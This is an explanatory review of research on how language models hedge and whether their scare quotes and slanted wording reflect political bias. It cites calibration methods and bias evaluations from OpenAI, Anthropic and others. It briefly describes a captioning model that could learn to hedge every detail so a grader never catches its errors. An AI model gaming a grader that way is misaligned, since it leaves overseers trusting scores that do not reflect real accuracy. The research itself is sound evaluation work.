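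The hedges may also have been justified. If a critical question reveals a real weakness, a model should qualify its claim. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell such cases from evasion. They searched for explicit concessions such as "you're right", but 96.7% of the defences contained none.

### Hedging on request

The main objection to the studies of individual hedges is that they tested short answers from models that had been told to hedge. Liu and Cohan say they asked the model to hedge when it was uncertain, but the prompt they print has no such condition. It instructs the model to convey its uncertainty by hedging, and a later instruction begins "Provide only your hedged answer".

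A model that follows this prompt closely will hedge even when its confidence is high. Qwen3-32B wrote that the gas in carbonated drinks is "likely" carbon dioxide, with a confidence of 1.00. It may have hedged because of the prompt, rather than because it fails to match its wording to its confidence. The same instruction could explain why hedges are so alike in the Gemini 3 models, if those models can answer most of the questions correctly and hedge anyway.

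Liu and Cohan checked whether their limit of one hedge per sentence was unnatural. When they removed it, three of the models still used only slightly more than one hedge per sentence on most datasets. But Liu and Cohan kept the instruction to hedge, so the check doesn't show what models do when nobody asks them to hedge. In 2024, models without that instruction didn't hedge at all, at least in short factual answers. Nobody seems to have measured the marker internal confidence of hedges that current models use unprompted.

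The link between hedges and confidence could be stronger in ordinary conversation, where a model can leave out hedges and may use them only when it is unsure. It could also be weaker, because a hedge may express politeness rather than doubt. Longer answers can contain several hedges of different strengths, and a doubt in one sentence may apply to the whole paragraph. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their accuracy study doesn't cover long answers.

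Models may also have learned when hedges are expected without using their own confidence. Yona and colleagues warn in the 2026 paper that a model might follow a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name. On questions about little-known people, that rule would look like faithful calibration, because models are also less sure of those answers.

A better test would start from ordinary conversations in which a model hedged some sentences and left others plain. Researchers would have the model answer the same message 20 more times, remove the hedges from the original sentences and count how many of the new replies contradict each one. If the hedges reflect confidence, the new replies should contradict the hedged sentences more often than the plain ones from the same original reply. To rule out the possibility that the model simply hedges whenever a name is rare, some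 conversations should ask about obscure people whose details the model gets right every time. A model that hedges according to its confidence would state those details plainly.

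## Where do models' hedges come from, and can training make them accurate?

Models learn to hedge from human writing, and later stages of training change how often they do it. Preference training, in which developers reward the kinds of answers raters prefer, has the best-documented effect of these stages, and it has mostly made models sound more certain. Newer methods can make a model's hedges follow its measured confidence much more closely, but researchers have tested them mainly on small models and on questions with checkable answers.

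All of this research concerns hedges. Nobody seems to have counted scare quotes in training data or tested how graders score them.

### Human text and example answers

A model first learns to predict the next word in a large amount of human text, where hedging depends on the kind of writing as well as the writer's doubt. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) counted expressions of certainty and doubt in several kinds of text. "100 per cent" was especially common in newspapers, often in quotations from people who said they were completely certain. "50 per cent" was much more common in books and Reddit comments than in scientific papers.

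Words that were common in these texts also tended to be common in commercial models' answers, with rank correlations between 0.33 and 0.53. This is weak evidence about where the models learned those words. Ulmer and colleagues could not check whether the models had trained on these texts, and other texts could produce a similar correlation, since "maybe" is more common than "conceivably" in almost any English.

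Developers then train the model on example answers to requests. Ulmer and colleagues took 10,000 examples from each of four public datasets and sorted the markers in them into strengtheners such as "certainly", weakeners such as "might", and neutral or ambiguous cases. Strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in Aya, OpenHermes-2.5 and UltraChat, but not in Tülu 3. However, most markers in every dataset except Aya were neutral or ambiguous, so the comparison leaves out much of the data.

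The balance of markers in a model's writing can also differ from the balance in its example answers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that models trained only on text and example answers used more weakeners than strengtheners, while models that had also gone through preference training did the opposite. Preference training therefore seems to be the main reason those models sounded so sure, even if the example answers already leaned toward strengtheners.

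### Reward models that penalise doubt

In the usual form of preference training, people choose which of two answers they prefer. Developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chat model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model gives hedged answers low scores, the chat model learns to stop hedging.

The reward model in *Relying on the Unreliable* gave plain statements, such as "It passed in 1998", an average score of 4.03. Statements with strengtheners, such as "It certainly passed in 1998", averaged 0.82, and statements with weakeners, or hedges, averaged −1.86. Human raters' choices showed a similar pattern, with a bias against weakeners but no preference for strengtheners.

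Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found the same problem in five reward models, including some of the highest-ranked. They compared direct answers with versions that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". A good reward model, they argue, should rank the four kinds of answer in this order:

direct and correct ≥ hedged and correct ≥ hedged and wrong ≥ direct and wrong.

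All five models preferred direct wrong answers to hedged wrong ones. Hedging the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by 22.6% on average. The test used only one, rather wordy hedge, and Fein and colleagues found that several of the newer models also penalise long answers. Repeating the test with an equally long opening that expresses no doubt would show how much of the penalty is for the doubt itself.

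Fein and colleagues also found a partial remedy. They averaged a reward model's internal numbers for hedged answers and subtracted the average for direct ones to get a direction that represents hedging. Removing that direction before the model computed its score reduced the penalty in all five models. The corrected models preferred direct answers on questions where they had ranked the options correctly, and hedged answers where they had not. Their average accuracy on a general test stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train a chat model with the corrected scores, so how much such a model would hedge is still unknown.

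### Graders that reward hedging

Developers often replace human raters with model graders, language models that score another model's answers against written criteria. Early studies found that these graders penalised hedges too. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that model graders were biased against epistemic markers. Human judges hardly reacted to them, and hedges lowered their accuracy only from 87.3% to 87.0%. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model assessed hedged and confident versions of job interviews, with the same technical content in both. It credited only two of the 11 hedged candidates with at least basic competence.

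A newer experiment found the opposite. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, took 96 answers about images from an older model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. They changed "there is" to "there appears to be" and added openings such as "Based on the visual information in the image". Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 all scored the altered answers higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. The three models also flagged fewer answers for describing things that weren't in the image, but only one to three fewer out of 96.

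Liang and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards style. But they added the hedges and the stock openings together, so either could have raised the scores. Some of the increase may also be deserved. The graders had flagged more than half of the original answers, and Fein and colleagues propose ranking a hedged error above an unhedged one. Separate averages for correct and incorrect answers would show whether the graders were rewarding appropriate caution.

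Training a model on graders' preferences can make it hedge more. In a large set of answer pairs labelled by model graders, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. After training on these pairs, LLaVA-1.5-7B hedged 2.3 times as often as before and used "seems to be" 4.1 times as often.

The developers of an image-captioning method described in *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) guard against this. A model could learn to hedge every detail so that the grader never catches it in an error. They therefore allow each caption a number of hedges that grows with its length, and multiply the reward by

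exp(−0.1 × number of hedges above the allowance).

One extra hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by about 39%.

How grading affects hedging depends on the task. Reward models that compare short factual answers have given higher scores to flat statements, while graders that check image descriptions for invented details may give higher scores to hedged ones. Unless the reward also depends on the model's confidence, the model can learn to hedge or to speak flatly without its hedges becoming more informative.

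### How often models hedge

Most comparisons have found that models hedge less than people. *Taking a stance* (Jiang and Hyland, 2026) compared 145 essays by British students with 145 by GPT-4 on the same topics. The students used 21.25 hedges per thousand words and GPT-4 used 7.46.

But GPT-4 also used far fewer boosters (words that strengthen a claim), with 3.05 per thousand words against the students' 9.88. Its essays therefore expressed both doubt and certainty less often, but in similar proportions, with about 2.4 hedges for every booster compared with the students' 2.2. The prompt also asked for "a persuasive writing style", which may have discouraged hedging. *Rhetorical distinctions*, a second comparison of ChatGPT and student essays, also found fewer hedges and boosters in ChatGPT's.

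The difference is smaller in conversation. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3 tried to persuade quiz-takers to choose particular answers. The people used hedging words roughly 40% more often than the models.

A low hedging rate matters most when the answers are unreliable. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these comparisons, and current models may hedge at quite different rates.

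### Politeness, caution and habit

Counting hedges can't show why a model uses them. Besides doubt and politeness, Jiang and Hyland mention a third reason human writers hedge, which is to protect themselves in case a claim turns out to be wrong. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) points out that earlier research on models doesn't separate genuine expressions of doubt from a hesitant style.

Ulmer and colleagues came closest to isolating politeness. They asked six commercial models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same 250 trivia questions in different imaginary settings. In one, the model played an employee trying to impress a boss; in another, it played a citizen addressing a monarch. In a neutral setting, most models expressed their confidence in words or in numbers, or not at all. When addressing a monarch, they almost always expressed uncertainty, often in both words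 and numbers.

The questions hadn't changed, so most of the extra hedging presumably came from the social setting. The hedges also didn't reliably match accuracy. In some settings a model used strengtheners only for correct answers and weakeners only for wrong ones, while in others the pattern was closer to the reverse. However, the models were role-playing, and playing a nervous subject well should involve hedging. The experiment shows that models can hedge for social reasons, but not how often they do so with ordinary users.

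Hedges that come from caution about serious consequences are harder to identify. People tend to hedge more when the stakes are high. A study summarised in *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) found that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a scenario was severe or the user sounded anxious. A model's wording can therefore depend on a conversation's emotional tone as well as on the evidence. Chatbots may also hedge medical and legal advice to protect their developers from liability, but no study seems to have measured this.

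Ulmer and colleagues think research has paid too little attention to such differences. Of the 53 publications on expressed uncertainty that they reviewed, 61% used numbers and only 19% dealt with hedges that fit naturally into an answer. They argue for "anthropomimetic" uncertainty, in which models imitate how people communicate doubt. They say a model should use the same words for similar levels of confidence, adapt to its user, explain why it is unsure, and do this in languages other than English.

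People's hedges don't reliably show how much they doubt a claim. People take "possible" to mean a higher probability when it refers to deafness than when it refers to insomnia, even if both are equally common. A model that copied human habits completely would also hedge out of deference to powerful people. Imitating human hedging makes sense only if developers choose which habits to copy, and they should probably put consistency before politeness.

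### From measured confidence to a hedge

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, train a model on its own answers after adding hedges that match its confidence. Their method, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, measures confidence by how much the model's answers to the same question agree, so it needs a list of questions but no correct answers.

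Suppose someone asks a model ten times what year a reform passed. It answers 1998 seven times, 1996 twice and 2001 once. Three of the other nine answers contradict each 1998 answer, so the confidence for 1998 is 1 − 3/9 = 0.67.

The method then converts 0.67 to "likely", using a table based on research into the probabilities that people associate with such phrases. Another language model rewrites the answer as "It is likely that the reform passed in 1998". Each 1996 answer contradicts eight of the other nine answers, so it gets a confidence of 0.11 and the phrase "almost impossible". The single 2001 answer gets a confidence of 0 and the word "impossible". All ten rewritten answers go into the training data, so the model should still choose 1998 about as often as before, but with a hedge.

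The last column of the table shows how often one model, OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters, used each hedge when tested on little-known facts after this training.

| Measured confidence | Hedge | Share of the trained model's answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible | 33.9% |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible | 20.3% |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely | 3.0% |
| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful | 15.9% |
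| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible | 7.2% |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely | 6.4% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely | 3.0% |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely | 7.5% |
| 0.90 to 1 | certain | 1.8% |

The training raised this model's faithfulness score from 0.52 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect and a model that never hedges scores about 0.5. Asking the untrained model to express uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. Training also improved two other small models' scores, from 0.52 to 0.71 and from 0.53 to 0.79. Adding a separate sentence such as "It is likely" after the answer worked less well than putting the hedge in the answer itself. A different set of hedges worked about equally well.

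The method takes fairly little computing time, with 15 hours to prepare the data and about two and a half hours to train each model on a single high-end chip. OLMo 2 lost a little accuracy, at most 3.6 percentage points on any of three question sets.

Despite its high faithfulness score, the trained model often answers oddly. In more than half of its answers, it offers a name or place and adds that this has no chance or almost no chance of being right. Asked who directed the film *Two of Us*, it replied that it was "unlikely" to be Bryan Elsley. This is less misleading than the untrained model's answer, which named Bruce Beresford without a hedge, but a person this unsure would say "I don't know" or "my best guess is Bryan Elsley". "Best guess" can express the same low probability as "unlikely" while still giving the user an answer.

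The accuracy test doesn't detect this problem. Eikema and colleagues counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in it, so "It is impossible that Woody Allen directed it" would count as correct for a film he directed.

### Prompts and rewards

*MetaFaith* (2025) describes prompts that get a model to reflect on its own confidence as it answers. They require no training and work with any model that can follow instructions. In a later comparison, they improved faithfulness about as much as Faithful Uncertainty Tuning did.

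That comparison comes from *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, in which Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) propose a third method. They first train a model to put a confidence score on each sentence it writes. They then sample several responses to each question and reward the model when its scores match the confidence they measure from those responses. They also reward correct answers, so that the model doesn't sacrifice accuracy.

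The unusual part is that the model also predicts how well it has done. If it expects 90% of its scores to match its measured confidence but only 40% do, the quality of its self-assessment is

1 − (0.9 − 0.4)² = 0.75.

When a response's scores are more faithful than the average for that question, the method multiplies its faithfulness advantage by 1 plus this number. Here the multiplier is 1.75, and a perfect prediction would make it 2. The model therefore learns most from responses with faithful scores and an accurate self-assessment.

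Finally, a separate language model turns the scores into hedges that suit the text. A sentence with a score of 0.67 might become "It probably passed in 1998" in a message to a friend and something more formal in a report. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* describes a similar rewriting step that gives each hedge a range of perceived confidence, although the ranges came from language models rather than human readers.

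Liu, Caciularu and colleagues tested the methods on ten tasks. They used a revised faithfulness score, so their figures aren't comparable with the ones reported above for Faithful Uncertainty Tuning.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, faithfulness | Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy | Qwen3-8B, faithfulness | Qwen3-8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompts | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
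| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
| Rewards without self-assessment (scores only) | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| Rewards with self-assessment (scores only) | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| The same, rewritten with hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

Two small models with the new training matched their wording to their confidence better than much stronger models did with MetaFaith prompts (GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70). Faithful Uncertainty Tuning reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 17 percentage points here, a larger loss than in its developers' own tests.

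Self-assessment reportedly improves results by up to 63% over ordinary reward training. That figure comes from Qwen3-8B, which ordinary reward training had made slightly less faithful. Llama scored 0.77 with ordinary reward training and 0.84 with self-assessment, an improvement of about 9%.

People preferred the rewritten answers to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit with the context. But a second model chose the words, using a number supplied by the model that answered the question.

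### Changing confidence inside the model

Steering changes a model's hidden states as it writes, without retraining it. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, found a direction in the hidden states that controls how much doubt a model expresses. Moving the states along this direction made the wording more hesitant or more assertive, depending on which way they were moved. The researchers used this to increase hedging when the model's answers to the same question disagreed in meaning.

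With Llama 3.1 8B, steering reduced confident wrong answers from 32.4% to 22.3% of all responses, averaged over three sets of questions. Most of the reduction came from refusals, which rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, while wrong answers of any kind fell by 6.7 percentage points. The other 3.4 points came from the model hedging more of its wrong answers. Correct answers also fell slightly, from 48.5% to 46.4%.

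Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, studied confidence stated as percentages instead of hedges. They trained a simple formula to predict from a model's hidden states how often the model would answer a question correctly. The direction in the hidden states that predicted accuracy was almost unrelated to the one that predicted the model's stated confidence. The model thus contained useful information about its reliability that its stated percentages mostly didn't reflect.

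For each question, they then steered the model's stated confidence towards its predicted accuracy. On mathematics problems, the average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral 7B and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen2.5 7B. Despite the paper's title, this is factual calibration, because the target is how often the model is right. Each stated confidence was an average of 50 responses, whereas a user would normally see one.

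The method collects the confidence separately from the answer, which matters because a model's internal directions for stated confidence and for accuracy diverged sharply when it had to state its confidence and solve the problem in one response. Their cosine similarity was as low as −0.63, where −1 means exactly opposite. Miao and Ungar suggest that the model may mistake the effort of solving a hard problem for confidence. An ordinary hedge is part of the answer, so it may have the same problem. A developer could get the percentage from a separate request and convert it to a hedge, but nobody appears to have tested this.

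### New tasks and longer answers

The gains carry over to some new tasks. Eikema and colleagues trained OLMo 2 only on questions about little-known facts, and it scored 0.76 and 0.77 on two other sets of trivia questions. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues trained on the same kind of questions, and their method scored at least 0.80 on all ten tasks, including mathematics. When they trained on mathematics problems instead, the average score was almost the same.

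They also write that Faithful Uncertainty Tuning works mainly on questions like those it was trained on, but their results don't support this. After the tuning, Qwen3-8B scored 0.57 on the training task and higher on eight of the nine others. Llama scored similarly on every task, between 0.63 and 0.70.

Longer answers are a bigger gap in the evidence. Worked solutions to mathematics problems are several sentences long, but each leads to one checkable result. Nobody seems to have tested these methods on a page of advice about a contract, where one reply may make 20 separate claims and another may cover different points.

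Measuring confidence by counting contradictions could greatly overstate it when few replies mention the claim. Suppose a model warns that a contract has a 30-day deadline, and only four of 20 further replies mention a deadline. Two give 30 days and two give another length. The formula gives a confidence of 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, because it counts the 16 replies that don't mention a deadline as agreeing. Among the replies that do mention one, only half agree. A model trained on the 0.9 figure would learn to write that the deadline is "very likely" 30 days, when "possibly" would be more accurate.

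## Do models' scare quotes convey a stance, and is it political bias?

Readers can take a model's scare quotes as a stance towards a word, even if the model has no consistent view of it. We don't know whether models use them more against one political side than the other. OpenAI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, have each published a test of political bias that lists scare quotes as a warning sign. Neither reports how often models use them, because the tests score whole answers and scare quotes are one of many possible faults.

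Researchers can check a hedge against how consistently the model repeats the claim. They could similarly check scare quotes by asking the model directly whether the quoted word is apt, but nobody seems to have done so.

### One pair of marks, several purposes

Suppose a user asks, "Would the death tax affect my family?" Many American opponents of the estate tax call it that. The model replies, 'The "death tax" applies only to large estates.' The quotation marks could have at least four purposes, and a slightly longer reply would show which one was meant.

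| Purpose | A reply that makes it plain |
|---|---|
| Repeating the user's words | You asked about the "death tax". It applies only to large estates. |
| Explaining a term | The estate tax, which opponents call the "death tax", applies only to large estates. |
| Flagging a dispute | Supporters of the estate tax object to the name "death tax". The tax applies only to large estates. |
| Dismissing the term | "Death tax" is a misleading name, because the tax applies only to large estates. |

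The original reply is compatible with all four. A user who dislikes the tax may well infer the last one, even if the model was only repeating the question.

"So-called" has the same problem. If Härtl and Seeliger are right that it sounds ironic with familiar terms, "the so-called death tax" will probably sound like a sneer to a user who has just typed "death tax". The same phrase could be a helpful introduction for someone who asked about inheriting a house and had never heard the term. A model often can't tell whether the reader already knows the term.

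Some of the quotation marks that models produce are harmless, because they signal that a word is a coinage and don't express criticism. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, was more likely to put quotation marks around words that were absent from its training data, such as "co-workplace" and "proto-poetry". Human writers also put quotation marks around new words more often.

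*Classification of Human- and AI-Generated Texts* (2023) found that more than 80% of the texts ChatGPT generated had no quotation marks of any kind, and that human texts used more quotation marks. The count includes ordinary quotations and film titles, and much newer models have replaced the one tested, so it is weak evidence about how models use scare quotes today.

### Delegitimising on purpose

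People do use scare quotes for political ends. *Scare quotes as scare tactics* (Waśniewska, 2026) studies texts on abortion, hate speech and LGBT+ rights by Centrum Życia i Rodziny, an ultraconservative Polish organisation. It examines how ordinary quotation, such as giving a name or borrowing a few of someone's words, can become scare quotes that undermine an opposing position or stir readers to act. The analysis is qualitative and covers one organisation, so it shows how the technique works but doesn't measure how common it is.

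Even an accurate quotation can convey a stance. If a campaigner reports that a minister defended "equality", readers who know the campaigner's politics will read the quotation marks as an attack on the word.

Sometimes the surrounding words make the stance clear. Improve the News' *Anthropic Releases Open-Source Tool to Test AI Political Bias* presents opposing views of a test by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The hostile view includes the phrases "so-called bias testing" and fake "safety" measures. The word "fake" would make "safety" sound just as contemptuous without the quotation marks.

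A chatbot's answer seldom comes with clues like these. A model has no party membership or history of campaigning by which readers could judge its purpose, so they may infer it from whatever politics they already suspect the model of having.

### Quoting a loaded term or repeating it

Leaving out scare quotes isn't always neutral. If a model answers that the death tax applies only to large estates, it uses the name that opponents of the tax prefer, and a supporter could reasonably object that it has taken a side. Scare quotes can be fairer in that case, because they let the model attribute the term to others without endorsing it.

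The objection to scare quotes is that, unlike a phrase such as "what opponents call the death tax", they don't identify who uses the term. A neutral name such as "estate tax" avoids the problem, but some disputes have no agreed neutral name. "Pro-life" and "pro-choice" are both names that movements chose for themselves, and replacing "pro-life" with "anti-abortion" can annoy the people it describes.

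There is some evidence that accepting a user's term can affect more than style. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions about ten disputes in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each pair asked the same thing in the vocabulary of opposing sides, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Ten models answered by choosing from five options and also in their own words.

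All ten models moved towards the side associated with the term in the question, with an average gap of 0.74 points on a five-point scale between the two versions. Changing the term made the seven open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs, compared with 4.2% for the three commercial models. Most of the commercial models' switches came from GPT-6 Luna, which switched in 20.9% of multiple-choice pairs. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite switched in at most 0.9%.

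Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that the paired terms aren't exact synonyms, so changing the term can slightly change the question. They also didn't report whether the models repeated, replaced or quoted the user's term in their answers. If a model's position shifted less when it put the term in quotation marks, the marks might be a sign that it had resisted the user's framing. A developer could test this by instructing a model to repeat the term in one set of answers and replace it with a neutral one in another, then comparing how far its position moved.

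### OpenAI's evaluation

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, drawn from American party platforms and cultural disputes. Each topic has five questions: a neutral one, plus a calm one and an emotionally charged one from each side. On immigration, the charged liberal question includes the phrase "racist border militarization", and the charged conservative one includes a complaint that the country is being invaded.

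A model grader, GPT-5 thinking, scores the answers from 0 to 1, where 1 is very biased. It looks for five kinds of bias:

- User invalidation: the answer dismisses the user's viewpoint in political terms and doesn't merely dispute the facts. OpenAI's example is putting the user's phrasing in scare quotes.
- User escalation: the answer repeats and amplifies the political stance in the question.
- Personal political expression: the model presents political opinions as its own.
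- Asymmetric coverage: the answer emphasises one side although the user didn't ask for a one-sided explanation.
- Political refusals: the model declines a political question without a good reason.

GPT-5 instant and GPT-5 thinking scored about 30% lower for bias than OpenAI's earlier models, including o3 (0.138) and GPT-4o (0.107). Even the reference answers, which OpenAI created to illustrate objectivity, scored above zero. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias. Charged questions produced moderate bias, and charged liberal ones produced the most.

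When an answer was biased, the model had usually stated an opinion as its own, covered one side more fully or amplified the user's language. User invalidation was rare, which suggests that ChatGPT seldom dismissed its users' political views in 2025. This is the best published evidence on that question.

The evidence about scare quotes is weaker, because OpenAI doesn't count them separately. The low score for invalidation could mean that the models rarely put users' words in scare quotes, or that they often did and the grader mistook the marks for ordinary quotation. Recognising scare quotes can be hard even for a careful human reader, as Nádraská found with newspaper reports. OpenAI used the reference answers to check the grader but doesn't report how accurately it identified each kind of bias.

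The grader, GPT-5 thinking, was also one of the models tested. If it treats quotation marks around "death tax" as neutral when it writes them, it may well do the same when it grades. Having people label a sample of quoted phrases would show how much the grader misses.

Another difficulty is that the definition of invalidation covers only the user's own phrasing. Two of OpenAI's sample questions, both from a liberal perspective, already contain the phrase 'family values' in quotation marks. A model that copied the marks would echo the user's distance from a conservative phrase, which is closer to escalation because it dismisses nothing the user believes. If a conservative user wrote the phrase without marks and the model added them, that would be invalidation. To be useful, a count of scare quotes would therefore have to include who used the term first and whether they put it in quotation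 marks.

OpenAI also applied its method to a sample of real conversations and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be higher. As a hypothetical example, if one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would equal 2% of the political ones.

### Equal help for both sides

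Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to 1,350 pairs of opposing requests on 150 topics. One pair, for example, asks for an essay defending a Democratic health policy and an essay defending a Republican policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades whether the two answers are similarly helpful. Gemini 2.5 Pro was even-handed in 97% of pairs, Grok 4 in 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 in 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, GPT-5 in 89% and Llama 4 in 66%. In Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%.

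Anthropic wants Claude to use neutral terms instead of politically loaded ones where it can, but the test doesn't score this separately. If two explanations were equally detailed and well supported but only one contained "so-called", the grader might detect the difference, or it might rate them as similarly helpful.

A separate measure, opposing perspectives, covers hedges, including caveats, statements of uncertainty and counterarguments introduced by words like "however" and "although". Anthropic presents a high score as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score, at 46%.

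Anthropic's documentation, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, makes the same score sound less flattering. The grader rates each answer from 1, a clear and confident argument, to 5, an answer so full of hedges that its position is hard to make out. An answer counts towards the 46% if the grader considers a rating of 4 or 5 more likely than not, so containing a "however" isn't enough by itself. Caveats don't affect the score for refusals, because a model can do what the user asked and still add a warning.

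The grader's identity matters here too. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes called a pair even-handed when one answer merely observed that the issue was complex and that people disagreed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 marked such pairs down for lack of substance. The two graders still agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise. But most pairs were even-handed, which makes agreement easy. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.55 for the two graders:

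kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The graders agreed 92% of the time, but a kappa of 0.55 implies that they would have agreed about 82% of the time by chance, so their agreement was only about 10 percentage points better than chance.

### Slanted wording

*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing distancing markers. It lists 38 techniques that can slant an answer without stating an opinion, including scare quotes, loaded labels, vague attributions such as "critics say", and writing that one side "noted" something while the other "claimed" it. Another is uneven hedging, in which a model states convenient facts flatly and hedges inconvenient ones.

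Their test pairs 50 subjects associated with the left with 50 associated with the right, for example gun control with Second Amendment rights. Models had to explain how good, bad, right or wrong each subject is, in five phrasings, which makes 1,000 pairs of questions. GPT-5.5 scored the difference in rhetoric between the two answers in each pair as 0 (none), 1 (slight) or 2 (frequent or obvious). Phan and colleagues average these scores into a percentage they call sentiment consistency, where higher means more similar treatment. GPT-5.5 also scored how fully each answer did what the user asked. Phan and colleagues then ran Anthropic's even-handedness test on most of the same models.

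| Model | Similar rhetoric for both sides | Helpfulness | Anthropic's even-handedness test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.3% | 64.3% | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% | 90% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% | 82% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% | 53% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% | 82% |
| Qwen3-14B, with extra training | 61.5% | 95.1% | 98% |

A model can thus do very well on Anthropic's test and poorly on this one. It can evidently give both sides equal help but use wording that a judge finds friendlier to one of them.

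Part of the gap may come from the choice of pairs. Anthropic pairs opposing positions on one issue, while Phan and colleagues also pair drag shows with beauty pageants, and empathy with logic. A writer with no political leanings could still say quite different things about the two topics in such a pair, and the judge might mistake the difference for bias.

The scores also depend on the judge. GPT-5.5's rhetoric was 41.7% consistent when Claude Opus 4.7 judged it and 26.8% when Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The models' ranking changes with the judge in some cases, although Phan and colleagues write that it stays the same. In their figures, Grok 4.3 scored below GPT-5.5 with three of the four judges and above it with Gemini.

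OpenAI's models improved from 28.4% for GPT-4o to 34.7% for o3 and 42.6% for GPT-5, but GPT-5.1 fell back to 31.9%. The improvement up to GPT-5 fits OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 was less biased than its predecessors.

None of this shows how much scare quotes contributed, because the judge returns only one score per pair and the side it favours. It doesn't identify which of the 38 techniques it found. Phan and colleagues could get a first estimate by counting quoted terms in the answers they already have.

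Their list also shows why a model can't avoid criticism just by dropping the marks. It treats scare quotes as unfair to the side whose term they surround, but it also treats adopting a side's preferred label as favouring that side. To avoid both faults, a model asked about the death tax would have to use a neutral name or say who uses the loaded one.

### When is a caveat fair?

Anthropic's measure of opposing perspectives treats caveats as a sign that a model considers other views. Phan and colleagues accept one brief caveat but lower the helpfulness score of an answer that contains many. The disagreement is partly about the task. A page of counterarguments gets in the way when a user asks for the case for gun control, but leaving them out could mislead a user who asks whether gun control works.

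When Phan and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the even-handedness instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, the similarity of its rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. Extra training raised both scores sharply in the small model Qwen3-14B. Phan and colleagues rewarded the model for answers that fell midway between a left-slanted and a right-slanted example, unless the answers were unhelpful. In the same training run, they rewarded direct, substantive answers to one-sided requests. They don't report whether the trained model used fewer scare quotes or just spread them more evenly.

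Uneven hedging is harder to judge than uneven praise. Suppose a model states flatly that a policy costs a certain amount but hedges the claim that it saves lives. The model may be biased against the policy, or it may have lower confidence in the second claim, in which case good calibration requires the hedge. A judge that reads only the two answers can't tell which. Repeating the questions and measuring the model's confidence in each claim would help, because uneven hedging suggests bias mainly when the model is equally confident in both claims.

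### What readers perceive as slanted

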